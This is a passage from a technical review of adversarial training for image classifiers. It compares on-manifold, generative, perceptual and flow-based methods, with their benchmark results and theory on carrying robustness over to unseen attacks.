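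These controls show that much of an improvement of this size is possible without a manifold, but they don't answer the reviewer's question because none of them adds a second kind of attack. Other evidence favours DMAT. When Lin and colleagues added a latent term to TRADES, the better pixel method, the average rose from 39.0% to 44.3%, so the latent attack contributes something that TRADES lacks. Most of the gain came from fog, JPEG and $L_2$, while accuracy under snow and Gabor fell by about a point each.

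The smaller differences may not be reliable. TRADES averages 39.0% in the 2020 paper and 41.1% in the 2021 paper, although both use the same weight for its penalty. That 2.1-point gap is larger than DMAT's 1.7-point lead over TRADES in the table, and neither paper reports error bars for its OM-ImageNet results. The 2021 paper also repeats the 2020 accuracies for AT and DMAT under the six attacks, so it isn't an independent replication of the main result.

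DMAT's pixel robustness also needs a stronger test than PGD. On CIFAR-10, where the generator reproduces images only roughly, Lau and colleagues found that DMAT again did better than AT on unseen attacks but more than ten points worse under AutoAttack. This lends some support to the doubts about DMAT in the review summary for Lin and colleagues' paper.

### Later training with generators

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) got much better results from generated images alone. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene from LSUN, using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Their attack changes a StyleGAN's style variables, which control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise variables, which control fine detail. It starts from random codes, so it doesn't require finding the code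 of each photograph first.

The attack has no fixed budget, so the researchers keep images realistic by training only on those that fool the classifier within ten steps. They checked the labels of 4,800 adversarial images by majority vote among three online workers, and 99.2% of the votes matched the intended label. Agreement was much higher than in the label checks on Song and colleagues' generated digits, at least for categories as broad as these.

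Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5%. The classifier averages 43.0% on StAdv, ReColorAdv and a perceptual attack, compared with 15.3% for a network trained on pixel PGD. Poursaeed and colleagues report averages of 42.1% and 13.0%, but each average leaves out the attack its network was trained on, so the two cover different attacks. The fair comparison with perceptual adversarial training is on PGD, StAdv and ReColorAdv, where the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%.

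The classifier also keeps 39.4% accuracy under pixel PGD, where OM-AT kept almost none. This may be because StyleGAN receives a separate grid of noise at every layer. In the last layers, the grid has one number for each pixel position, so the attacker can make many fine changes that a style code cannot express. If so, the generator's range includes something close to pixel noise, and the training is less purely on-manifold than it looks. The experiments also differ in dataset and network, and the strength of the PGD test matters, since OM-AT kept 21.7% accuracy under a single step.

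In *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the generator and classifier together. One network produces a harmful change to the latent code, the generator turns it into an image of a requested class, and a discriminator penalises images or labels that don't look genuine. Across five datasets, the method had higher clean accuracy than the other adversarially trained networks. It also had higher robust accuracy except in three settings, which all involved GAN-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

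These results are little evidence of protection against new kinds of attack, because the tests used only pixel attacks and attacks that search a GAN's latent space. Zhang and colleagues argue that generated examples include pixel perturbations as a special case, but their proof lets the attacker pick any image in the pixel ball, even one the generator can't produce. They acknowledge that a generator learned from limited data will miss some pixel perturbations, and suggest adding an ordinary pixel attack to the training, which would combine a latent and a pixel loss, as DMAT does.

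In adversarial training, diffusion models now mostly supply extra training images, which researchers then attack in pixel space. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use up to 50 million such images on CIFAR-10. They also train the classifier so that its features for each attacked image resemble a frozen diffusion model's internal activations for the clean version. In both uses, the attacker never searches the diffusion model's latent space.

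All their networks train on $L_\infty$ attacks, so their $L_2$ tests measure transfer, but only to another threat model that bounds pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, matching the diffusion features raised $L_2$ accuracy from 62.3% to 66.1% without extra images, and from 70.3% to 71.8% with 20 million. On ImageNet, the extra images alone raised $L_2$ accuracy from 40.0% to 43.5% for one architecture but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.8% for another. Adding feature matching raised the two accuracies to 47.6% and 55.8%.

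Huang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from the diffusion model or just from using a network trained on noisy images. They replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the $L_\infty$ attack fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which is lower than with no feature matching. Learning to generate images therefore seems to produce features that help a classifier, even when training includes no on-manifold attack.

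Latent attacks remain effective against adversarially trained networks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tests several latent attacks on four of these networks. DiffAttack, an early diffusion-based method, reduces their average accuracy to 43.9%. The paper's own attack searches a diffusion model's latent space using only the classifier's output scores, and it reduces the average to 5.5% with 120 queries per image.

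## Does perceptual adversarial training protect against new attacks?

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) protects a network against new attacks better than training on pixel balls does, mainly by making it much more robust to warped and recoloured images. But PAT lowers clean accuracy and gives almost no protection against the strongest attack in its own threat model. Its advantage is also smaller in later benchmarks that cover more kinds of attack.

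### Results on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers with several methods and tested each on four attacks: $L_\infty$ with a budget of 8/255, $L_2$ with a budget of 1, StAdv (which warps the image) and ReColorAdv. They used AutoAttack for the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks. PAT did not use any of the four attacks in training. Its self-bounded version measures LPIPS with the network being trained and uses a bound of 0.5, while its AlexNet-bounded version uses a fixed AlexNet and a bound of 1. The table gives accuracies in per cent. LPA, the stronger of the two perceptual attacks, has an AlexNet bound of 0.5 here.

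| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ AT | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $L_2$ AT | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| AT on all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
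| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The network in the third row was trained on whichever of the four attacks did the most damage to each image. Self-bounded PAT matches its union accuracy without training on any of the four, and takes a quarter of the time to train. The paper gives no error bars, so the half-point difference between them is too small to treat as an improvement. AlexNet-bounded PAT scores 6.4 points higher than the third-row network on union accuracy but 12.4 points lower on clean images.

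Manifold regularisation, which Jin and Rinard proposed in 2020, adds random noise to images and penalises the network if the noise changes which of its units are active. It uses no adversarial examples. Its union accuracy is almost the same as self-bounded PAT's, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 45.6% for self-bounded PAT, 48.5% for AlexNet-bounded PAT and 25.3% for $L_2$ AT. These means do not cover the same attacks. The 25.3% matches the accuracies in the table only if the mean includes LPA, where $L_2$ AT scores almost zero. PAT's means leave out LPA because PAT trains on a fast version of it. On the three attacks that neither method trained on ($L_\infty$, StAdv and ReColorAdv), the means are 49.2% for self-bounded PAT, 53.6% for AlexNet-bounded PAT and 33.6% for $L_2$ AT. PAT's lead on these attacks is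 therefore 16 to 20 points, compared with 20 to 23 points in the published means.

### Results on ImageNet-100

The experiment on ImageNet-100 added the JPEG attack and used the medium budgets from the study with human viewers.

| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ AT | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
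| $L_2$ AT | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| AT on a random attack | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Training on the worst of all five attacks would have taken too much computation here, so Laidlaw and colleagues picked one attack at random for each training step. The resulting model had a union accuracy of only 0.9%.

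Both versions of PAT have more than twice the union accuracy of $L_2$ AT. The mean over unseen attacks again overstates PAT's lead, because the paper's 31.5% for $L_2$ AT includes LPA. On the four attacks that neither method trained on, $L_2$ AT averages 39.2%, self-bounded PAT 48.6% and AlexNet-bounded PAT 45.6%. All of PAT's advantage comes from StAdv and ReColorAdv. On the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and JPEG attacks, AlexNet-bounded PAT stays within one percentage point of $L_2$ AT, and self-bounded PAT is slightly worse.

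### What PAT costs

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 86.8% with $L_\infty$ AT to 82.4% with self-bounded PAT and 71.6% with AlexNet-bounded PAT. Accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack falls from 49.0% to 30.2% and 28.7%, respectively. Someone who expects only small pixel perturbations would do better with $L_\infty$ AT.

How much clean accuracy PAT loses depends on what it is compared with. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet-bounded PAT has slightly higher clean accuracy than $L_2$ AT and twice the union accuracy.

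PAT performs worst under the threat model it was designed for and much better against unseen attacks. LPA reduces the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks to 2.1% and 9.8%, and that of the ImageNet-100 networks to 2.4% and 1.6%. Even the 9.8% comes from a network trained with a bound of 1, twice the distance allowed in the test. This gap between PAT's own threat model and unseen attacks is possible because PAT trains on Fast-LPA, which finds far fewer errors than LPA does.

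### Why does the protection carry over?

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the protection against new attacks to the perceptual distance. Different kinds of attack move images by similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate LPIPS bound comes close to covering them all, while no bound on pixel distance of a usable size does.

The simplest version of this account fails on CIFAR-10. In that version, the classifier resists other attacks because it labels every image within the LPIPS bound correctly and those attacks' images all lie within the bound. But LPA finds errors within the bound for at least 90% of test images, and many of the other attacks' images lie outside it. The average distance between the other attacks' images and the originals is 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, compared with a training bound of 1, and 0.88 when measured with a PAT-trained network, compared with a bound of 0.5.

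The protection must therefore be partial. PAT makes a network less sensitive to a wide range of changes, which is enough to stop many attacks that search only for warps or colour shifts, but not LPA, which can combine every kind of change.

### Is it the distance or the size of the bound?

PAT may instead do well because it trains on larger changes than its competitors do. Without a projection step, Fast-LPA often exceeds the stated bound, and this contributes much of self-bounded PAT's union accuracy. The stated bound matters just as much. The table shows AlexNet-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 with three bounds. Dai and colleagues trained the network in the first row, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained the other two.

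| Training bound | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

At a bound of 0.5, PAT performs almost the same as $L_2$ AT, which has 85.0% clean accuracy and 4.0% union accuracy. Union accuracy improves only as the bound grows, mostly because accuracy against StAdv rises, while accuracy on clean images and against both pixel attacks falls.

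Laidlaw and colleagues use the size of the training bound to explain why AlexNet-bounded PAT does better than self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10. The average test attack exceeds the bound by 13% for AlexNet-bounded PAT and by 76% for self-bounded PAT. When they trained the AlexNet-bounded network with a bound of 0.7 to make the two cases more alike, its results moved closer to those of self-bounded PAT.

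They also noticed that PAT was more accurate under StAdv and ReColorAdv than networks trained on those attacks. AlexNet-bounded PAT has 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on StAdv. They suspected that the specialised network had trained on changes that were too small, so they doubled its perturbation budget in training and left the test unchanged. Its accuracy under StAdv rose to 76.1%, well above PAT's. Doubling the budget for ReColorAdv raised accuracy from 65.0% to 81.2%, compared with 71.0% for self-bounded PAT. PAT's advantage over the specialised networks therefore came from training on larger changes.

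The same experiment shows that training on larger perturbations isn't enough to protect against other types of attack. The network trained on StAdv's spatial warps with the doubled budget has almost no robustness to noise, with 0.2% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack and 0.5% under $L_2$. Its union accuracy is 0.2%, and that of its ReColorAdv counterpart is zero.

Enlarging a pixel ball helps more than this, but only up to a point. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks with a range of budgets, measured on pixel values from 0 to 255, and scored them on six unseen attacks, including Elastic, Fog and Snow. The score compares a network's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training on the attack itself, and 100 means the two are equal. Raising the $L_\infty$ budget from 4 to 32 lowered the average score from 42.3 to 31.8. With $L_2$ training, the score rose from 40.0 at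 a budget of 600 to 50.7 at 2,400, then stopped improving while clean accuracy kept falling.

ImageNet-100 gives the cleanest comparison of the two accounts, because $L_2$ AT and AlexNet-bounded PAT have almost the same clean accuracy there (75.3% and 75.7%) and do about equally well under all three pixel and frequency attacks. Yet PAT is 16 points better under StAdv and 10 points better under ReColorAdv, and it did not gain this robustness by giving up more clean accuracy. This favours the perceptual distance, although the comparison rests on one network of each kind. Most plausibly, the bound has to be large for the protection to carry over to new attacks, and the distance determines which kinds of attack it protects against.

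### A bound on the damage from a new attack

Dai and colleagues asked in 2022 when robustness to one threat model should extend to a larger one. The source threat model, $S$, is the one used in training, and the target, $T$, is the one the attacker uses. For an original image $x$, $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ are the sets of images that each permits. Both contain $x$, and $T(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$. $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the worst-case losses under the two threat models, averaged over the data.

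The theory splits the classifier into features $h(x)$ and a final part that turns them into class scores. The variation of the features measures how far apart two permitted images can be:

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\Big].$$

Their theorem states that

$$R_T - R_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T),$$

where $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $\sigma$ how fast the scores can change with the features. The reasoning is short:

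1. Let $x_T$ be the worst image in $T(x)$. Since $S(x)$ contains $x$, the worst loss in $S(x)$ is at least the loss at $x$.
2. For this image, the gap between the two worst-case losses is therefore at most the loss at $x_T$ minus the loss at $x$.
3. That difference is at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between the features of $x_T$ and $x$.
4. Both images belong to $T(x)$, so this distance is at most the largest distance between any two images in $T(x)$. Averaging over the data gives the theorem.

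The defender can't use this directly, because the variation depends on the unknown target. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function $s$, an increasing function with $s(0) = 0$ that satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every set of features the network could learn. If such a function exists, the defender can lower the limit on variation within the target by reducing variation within the source, without knowing the target.

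The two-dimensional example shows how an expansion function can fail to exist. Suppose the only feature is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. On-manifold training permits only horizontal moves, so the source variation depends on $w_1$ alone. If $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 10$, the source variation is zero, but an attacker who can move vertically still changes the feature. No expansion function exists in this case, which is consistent with on-manifold training failing to protect against pixel noise.

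Now let the source be the perceptual ellipse in which leaving the line has a price of $c \ge 1$, and let the target be the ordinary $L_2$ ball of the same radius $\varepsilon$. The variations are

$$V(h,S) = 2\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2/c^2}, \qquad V(h,T) = 2\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2} \;\le\; c\,V(h,S).$$

An expansion function therefore exists for every finite $c$, and its slope is $c$. A blind distance that assigns too large a value to an invisible change gives a correspondingly weak guarantee.

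Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between pixel balls when the features are linear and the network cannot be arbitrarily more sensitive in one direction than another. For real networks they could only measure variation, so they saved 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks for each source and drew the lowest straight line above all the measurements. The slope was 1.00 from the $L_\infty$ ball of 8/255 to its union with an $L_2$ ball of 0.5, and 16.12 from that $L_2$ ball to the same union, which makes the second guarantee 16 times as loose. They didn't plot a slope for warps or colour shifts, and they acknowledge that their bounds can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

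### Variation regularisation

The theory suggests adding the source variation to the training objective. Variation regularisation minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In most of the experiments, $h(x)$ is simply the list of class scores.

The penalty also helps without LPIPS. A CIFAR-10 network trained on a small $L_2$ ball has less than 1% accuracy when the attacker can use either that ball or StAdv. Adding the penalty raises this to 34.4% and lowers clean accuracy only from 88.5% to 85.2%. For a network trained on the $L_\infty$ ball, the penalty gives a smaller gain, from 4.4% to 18.6%, and lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

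The table shows what the penalty adds to AlexNet-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10.

| Training bound | $\lambda$ | Clean | $L_\infty$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 34.9 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
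| 1.0 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

At a bound of 0.5, the stronger penalty acts much like a larger bound, raising accuracy under StAdv and lowering it under the $L_\infty$ attack. But union accuracy reaches 24.9% while clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, compared with 15 points when the bound is doubled. This network has higher clean and union accuracy than the one trained on all four test attacks. At a bound of 1, the stronger penalty raises union accuracy by just one point but triples accuracy under LPA.

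These results weaken the claim that only a larger bound can make PAT's protection carry over to new attacks, but they call for some caution. Nearly all of the improvement at a bound of 0.5 appears between $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and repeated runs would be needed to show how reliable so sudden a jump is. The improvement is also absent against both pixel attacks, for which Dai and colleagues use AutoAttack. The attacks that become less successful lack AutoAttack's safeguards against poor step sizes and vanishing gradients, so part of the gain could come from attacks failing to find errors that still exist. Running PWCF, the slower but more reliable perceptual attack, on these networks would help to settle this.

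### MultiRobustBench

Four or five attacks at one strength each are a narrow test. In 2023, *MultiRobustBench* compared 16 CIFAR-10 defences on 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). A defence's score on each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. Two leaderboards rank the defences by their average and lowest scores, respectively.

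PAT ranks only sixth by average score. The top defence, with 67.8, trained on three pixel balls and used a second network to generate helpful noise. The runner-up, with 65.4, trained on an $L_2$ ball alone. Unlike PAT, both had extra training data and a larger architecture. The choice of attacks also favours them, because five of the nine types limit the size of changes to pixel values or JPEG frequencies, while PAT is strongest against warps and colour shifts. PAT has the best score of all 16 defences under StAdv, at 50.4.

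PAT with variation regularisation has the highest worst-case score, at 3.30, and plain PAT is second at 3.04. Even the best defence therefore keeps only about 3% of a specialised network's accuracy against the attack it handles worst. All 16 defences have lower worst-case scores than a classifier that guesses at random. PAT is the least bad choice against an attacker who can pick any of the 180 attacks, but it offers almost no protection.

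PAT is weak against Elastic, a smoother relative of StAdv, so its success against StAdv evidently doesn't extend to every way of bending an image. In separate training runs with PAT, the lowest score for Elastic fell as training went on, while scores for the other attack types mostly improved. Adding Elastic to the training made little difference.

These runs also tested two standard ways of improving pixel robustness, extra training data and larger networks. Adding a million generated images raised PAT's average score to 69.1, which is higher than any on the leaderboard but not directly comparable, because the runs used weaker pixel attacks. However, the extra images reduced the lowest scores under StAdv and ReColorAdv, the attacks where PAT is most useful. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

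### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues call their benchmark ImageNet-UA. A revised version, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), introduced eighteen new attacks. The benchmark's main score is the average accuracy under eight of its attacks. Four are JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor. The other four are Wood, which overlays a pattern of rings; Glitch, which shifts the colours within horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons; and Pixel, which makes parts of the picture blocky.

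Kang and colleagues tested PAT on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best network trained on a pixel ball scored 22.6%, PAT 26.2%, and PAT with variation regularisation 29.5%. PAT's lead of 3.6 points is much smaller than in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. This is unsurprising because many of the attacks make plainly visible changes, and PAT is designed only for changes that people would not notice. The gain from variation regularisation matters more than its size suggests, because the score includes attacks, such as Wood and Glitch, that Dai and colleagues did not use.

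Some methods that don't use a perceptual distance also do well. PixMix blends training images with complex patterns, and adding it to $L_\infty$ training at 4/255 raised the score on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark from 37.3% to 45.1%. The noise-generating defence that leads MultiRobustBench's average ranking scored 51.1% on the same version. Kang and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best network trained on a pixel ball, but one of their tables lists an $L_2$-trained network of the same architecture at 45.8%, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

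On the full ImageNet, DINOv2 scores highest, at about 27%, compared with 13.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. DINOv2 is a large network that learned from unlabelled images without adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 86.1%, compared with the ResNet-50's 56.1%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, also trained without adversarial training, scores 19.2% even though a 4/255 pixel attack reduces its accuracy to zero. Kang and colleagues did not train PAT at this scale, so we can't tell from their results whether it would improve a network like DINOv2.

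### Random distortions

PAT also helps slightly against distortions that aren't adversarial. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-100 pictures with random noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. They measured how much each network's error rate rose above its rate on clean images, relative to the rise for AlexNet. The average was 0.55 with ordinary training, 0.42 with $L_\infty$ AT, 0.41 with $L_2$ AT, 0.39 with AlexNet-bounded PAT and 0.37 with self-bounded PAT. This measure counts only the additional errors, so it doesn't penalise PAT for its lower clean accuracy. Other methods may still give higher total accuracy on distorted pictures. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that training on a small $L_2$ ball did so.

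## Can an invertible generator remove both requirements?

An invertible generator removes the need for a relaxed algorithm, but only for changes to the latent code, and it does not supply exact knowledge of a low-dimensional manifold. Lau and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to avoid both requirements, arguing that on-manifold training needs exact manifold information and perceptual training needs a relaxed algorithm. Their generator is a normalizing flow, which gives every image a code and recovers the image exactly from that code.

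### How a flow gets exact codes

The flow they use is Glow, which dates from 2018. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, had already used it to perturb images. Its main building block, the coupling layer, splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2\, e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1).$$

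The functions $s$ and $t$ can be any neural networks, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting them. Since $y_1$ equals $x_1$, we can recompute $s$ and $t$ from the output and solve for $x_2 = (y_2 - t(y_1))\,e^{-s(y_1)}$. If the input is $(2, 3)$ and the networks give $e^{s} = 2$ and $t = 1$, the output is $(2, 7)$, and $(7 - 1)/2$ recovers the 3. Glow stacks many such layers and mixes the colour channels between them, so that the layers together change every number. The stack is invertible because each layer is. The code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

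### The joint space threat model

Write $g$ for the flow, so that $g^{-1}(x)$ is the code of the image $x$. The joint space threat model lets the attacker change the code by $\lambda$ and then the resulting pixels by $\delta$:

$$\max_{\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty \le \eta,\;\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(g(g^{-1}(x) + \lambda) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

PGD can search this set directly. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both changes, updates both, and clips each to its own box. On CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues report a pixel budget of 8/255 and a latent budget of 0.002. Every attacked image contains both kinds of change, whereas dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) puts them in separate images.

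The full training method, interpolated joint space adversarial training, adds robust mixup, which blends images first and then attacks the blend. Applying ordinary mixup to images that have already been attacked weakens the attack, because a blend of two harmful changes is rarely the most harmful change to the blended image.

### The lemma

Lau and colleagues connect their threat model to the neural perceptual one with a lemma. It says that if the attacker leaves the pixels alone, so that $\delta = 0$, the joint space threat model is a neural perceptual threat model whose feature map is $\phi = g^{-1}$. The perceptual threat model then allows the images $\tilde x$ with

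$$\lVert g^{-1}(\tilde x) - g^{-1}(x) \rVert_\infty \le \eta,$$

and the proof has to show that these are the same images as $g(g^{-1}(x) + \lambda)$ with $\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty \le \eta$.

1. Take an image $\tilde x = g(g^{-1}(x) + \lambda)$ from the latent attack. Applying $g^{-1}$ to both sides gives $g^{-1}(\tilde x) = g^{-1}(x) + \lambda$. Its perceptual distance from $x$ is therefore $\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty$, which is at most $\eta$.
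2. Take any image $\tilde x$ within perceptual distance $\eta$ of $x$, and set $\lambda = g^{-1}(\tilde x) - g^{-1}(x)$. This change fits in the box, and $g(g^{-1}(x) + \lambda) = g(g^{-1}(\tilde x)) = \tilde x$, so the latent attack can reach the image.

The first step needs each generated image to have only one code, and the second needs every image to have a code. A GAN fails the second condition and may fail the first.

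In latent coordinates the constraint is a box, so projection only requires clipping each coordinate. RLAT searches over feature changes $u$ without checking that some image produces them. With an invertible feature map that check is unnecessary, because the image $g(g^{-1}(x) + u)$ always produces $u$. The search is still approximate, since the loss depends on deep networks and PGD can miss its maximum.

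The lemma has two minor limitations. Laidlaw and colleagues define their threat model with the $L_2$ distance between features, so a literal special case would use a ball in latent space instead of the box. This makes no practical difference, because projecting onto a ball is just as easy. A flow can also output pixel values below 0 or above 1 unless its last layer prevents this, and clipping them to the valid range changes the latent code, possibly by more than the budget allows.

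### Exact codes are not an exact manifold

The proof does not require the flow to have learned anything about images, so the identity map, $g(z) = z$, also satisfies the lemma. It is invertible, every image has a code (its own pixel values), and the resulting "perceptual" threat model is the ordinary $L_\infty$ pixel ball.

Exact manifold information, as Lin and colleagues defined it, requires every image in the data to have a code and every code to produce an image that could occur as data. A flow meets the first condition but not the second, because its range is all of pixel space, so some codes produce random noise. Restricting the attacker to the flow's range therefore rules out no images, and only the latent budget keeps the attacker near plausible ones.

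What a trained flow does supply is a way of measuring distance, and this can imitate a manifold. In the two-dimensional example, a perceptual distance with the features $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ charged a price $c$ for leaving the line. That feature map is itself a simple flow. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the line and a small standard deviation $s$ across it. Flows learn by maximising the likelihood of the data under a normal distribution of codes. If the only thing to learn is $c$, the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

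$$\log c - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 s^2,$$

which is largest at $c = 1/s$. With $s = 0.01$, training sets the price at 100. The thinner the data, the more the flow charges for leaving them.

For the classifier $x_1 + 10x_2$ at the point $(1, 0)$, a latent box of half-width $\eta$ can lower the score by $\eta(1 + 10/c)$, where $c$ is the factor by which the generator shrinks off-manifold moves. To flip the output, the attacker needs a budget of 0.091 with the identity map ($c = 1$) and 0.91 with $c = 100$, which is close to the on-manifold value of 1. This protection weakens quickly in higher dimensions, because a box lets all the latent codes move at once. With 3,052 off-manifold directions, each with a weight of 10 and $c = 100$, the attacker needs a budget of only 0.0033.

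If the data lie exactly on the line, $s$ is zero and the likelihood grows without limit as $c$ grows, so no best flow exists in the case the on-manifold threat model assumes. Real flows have a related problem. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (Osada, 2023) draws on earlier findings that density models such as flows become extremely sensitive to small input changes off the data manifold, and that this sensitivity is connected to reconstruction error. A flow's inverse is exact in theory but can therefore be inaccurate when computed, particularly for the unusual images an attack looks for.

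Perturbing Glow's code can also change an image in ways that are clearly off-manifold. The flow that Lau and colleagues trained divides its code into four levels. When they attacked only the first level, the changes to a leopard image resembled PGD noise or the Gabor attack's stripes. The changes began to follow the leopard's shape only at higher levels.

### What the lemma leaves out

The lemma does not cover the pixel change $\delta$, which the full attack always includes. Adding it after the latent change can move the image far outside the latent box. If the code changes 100 times as much as $x_2$ and the latent budget is 0.2, moving $x_2$ by 0.03 shifts the code by 3, fifteen times the budget. A larger perceptual bound could contain the whole joint set, but it would also allow many other images, so the two threat models would no longer be equal.

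Little evidence supports the word "perceptual" here either. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people thousands of image pairs and found that LPIPS tracked what they noticed. No comparable study exists for the inverse of Glow. Lau and colleagues support their claim that the joint attack preserves an image's meaning with sample pictures, which are reasonable evidence about small budgets but don't establish how a given distance corresponds to what people notice.

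Their 2021 abstract described the joint model as a special case of the neural perceptual threat model that needs no additional relaxation. The abstract of the 2023 journal version omits this claim, but still states that perceptual methods require relaxation and that the flow ensures "the exact manifold assumption holds". The omission is not a retraction, and the lemma is correct for latent changes, but the 2023 abstract fits the full threat model better.

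### A flow in place of a GAN

To test whether exact codes help, Lau and colleagues ran the same joint training on CIFAR-10 with a GAN and with a flow. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Elastic, JPEG and $L_2$ are the unseen attacks, and the last column gives the average accuracy across them.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | $L_2$ | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
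| AT, 8/255 | 84.2 | 49.9 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 18.8 | 30.2 |
| AT, 16/255 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
| AT with mixup | 86.5 | 47.9 | 41.3 | 59.1 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 37.7 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 53.9 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| DMAT, GAN | 82.8 | 45.0 | 34.1 | 56.7 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| Joint attack, GAN | 76.4 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| Joint attack, flow | 82.8 | 53.2 | 47.5 | 59.7 | 28.8 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
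| Full method | 83.2 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 37.6 |

Replacing the GAN with a flow raises clean accuracy from 76.4% to 82.8% and accuracy under PGD from 47.0% to 53.2%. The paper's text reports these gains as about 10% and 14%, more than its table supports. The reported gain of about nine points under unseen attacks matches the table. It comes from the Elastic and JPEG attacks, while accuracy under $L_2$ falls.

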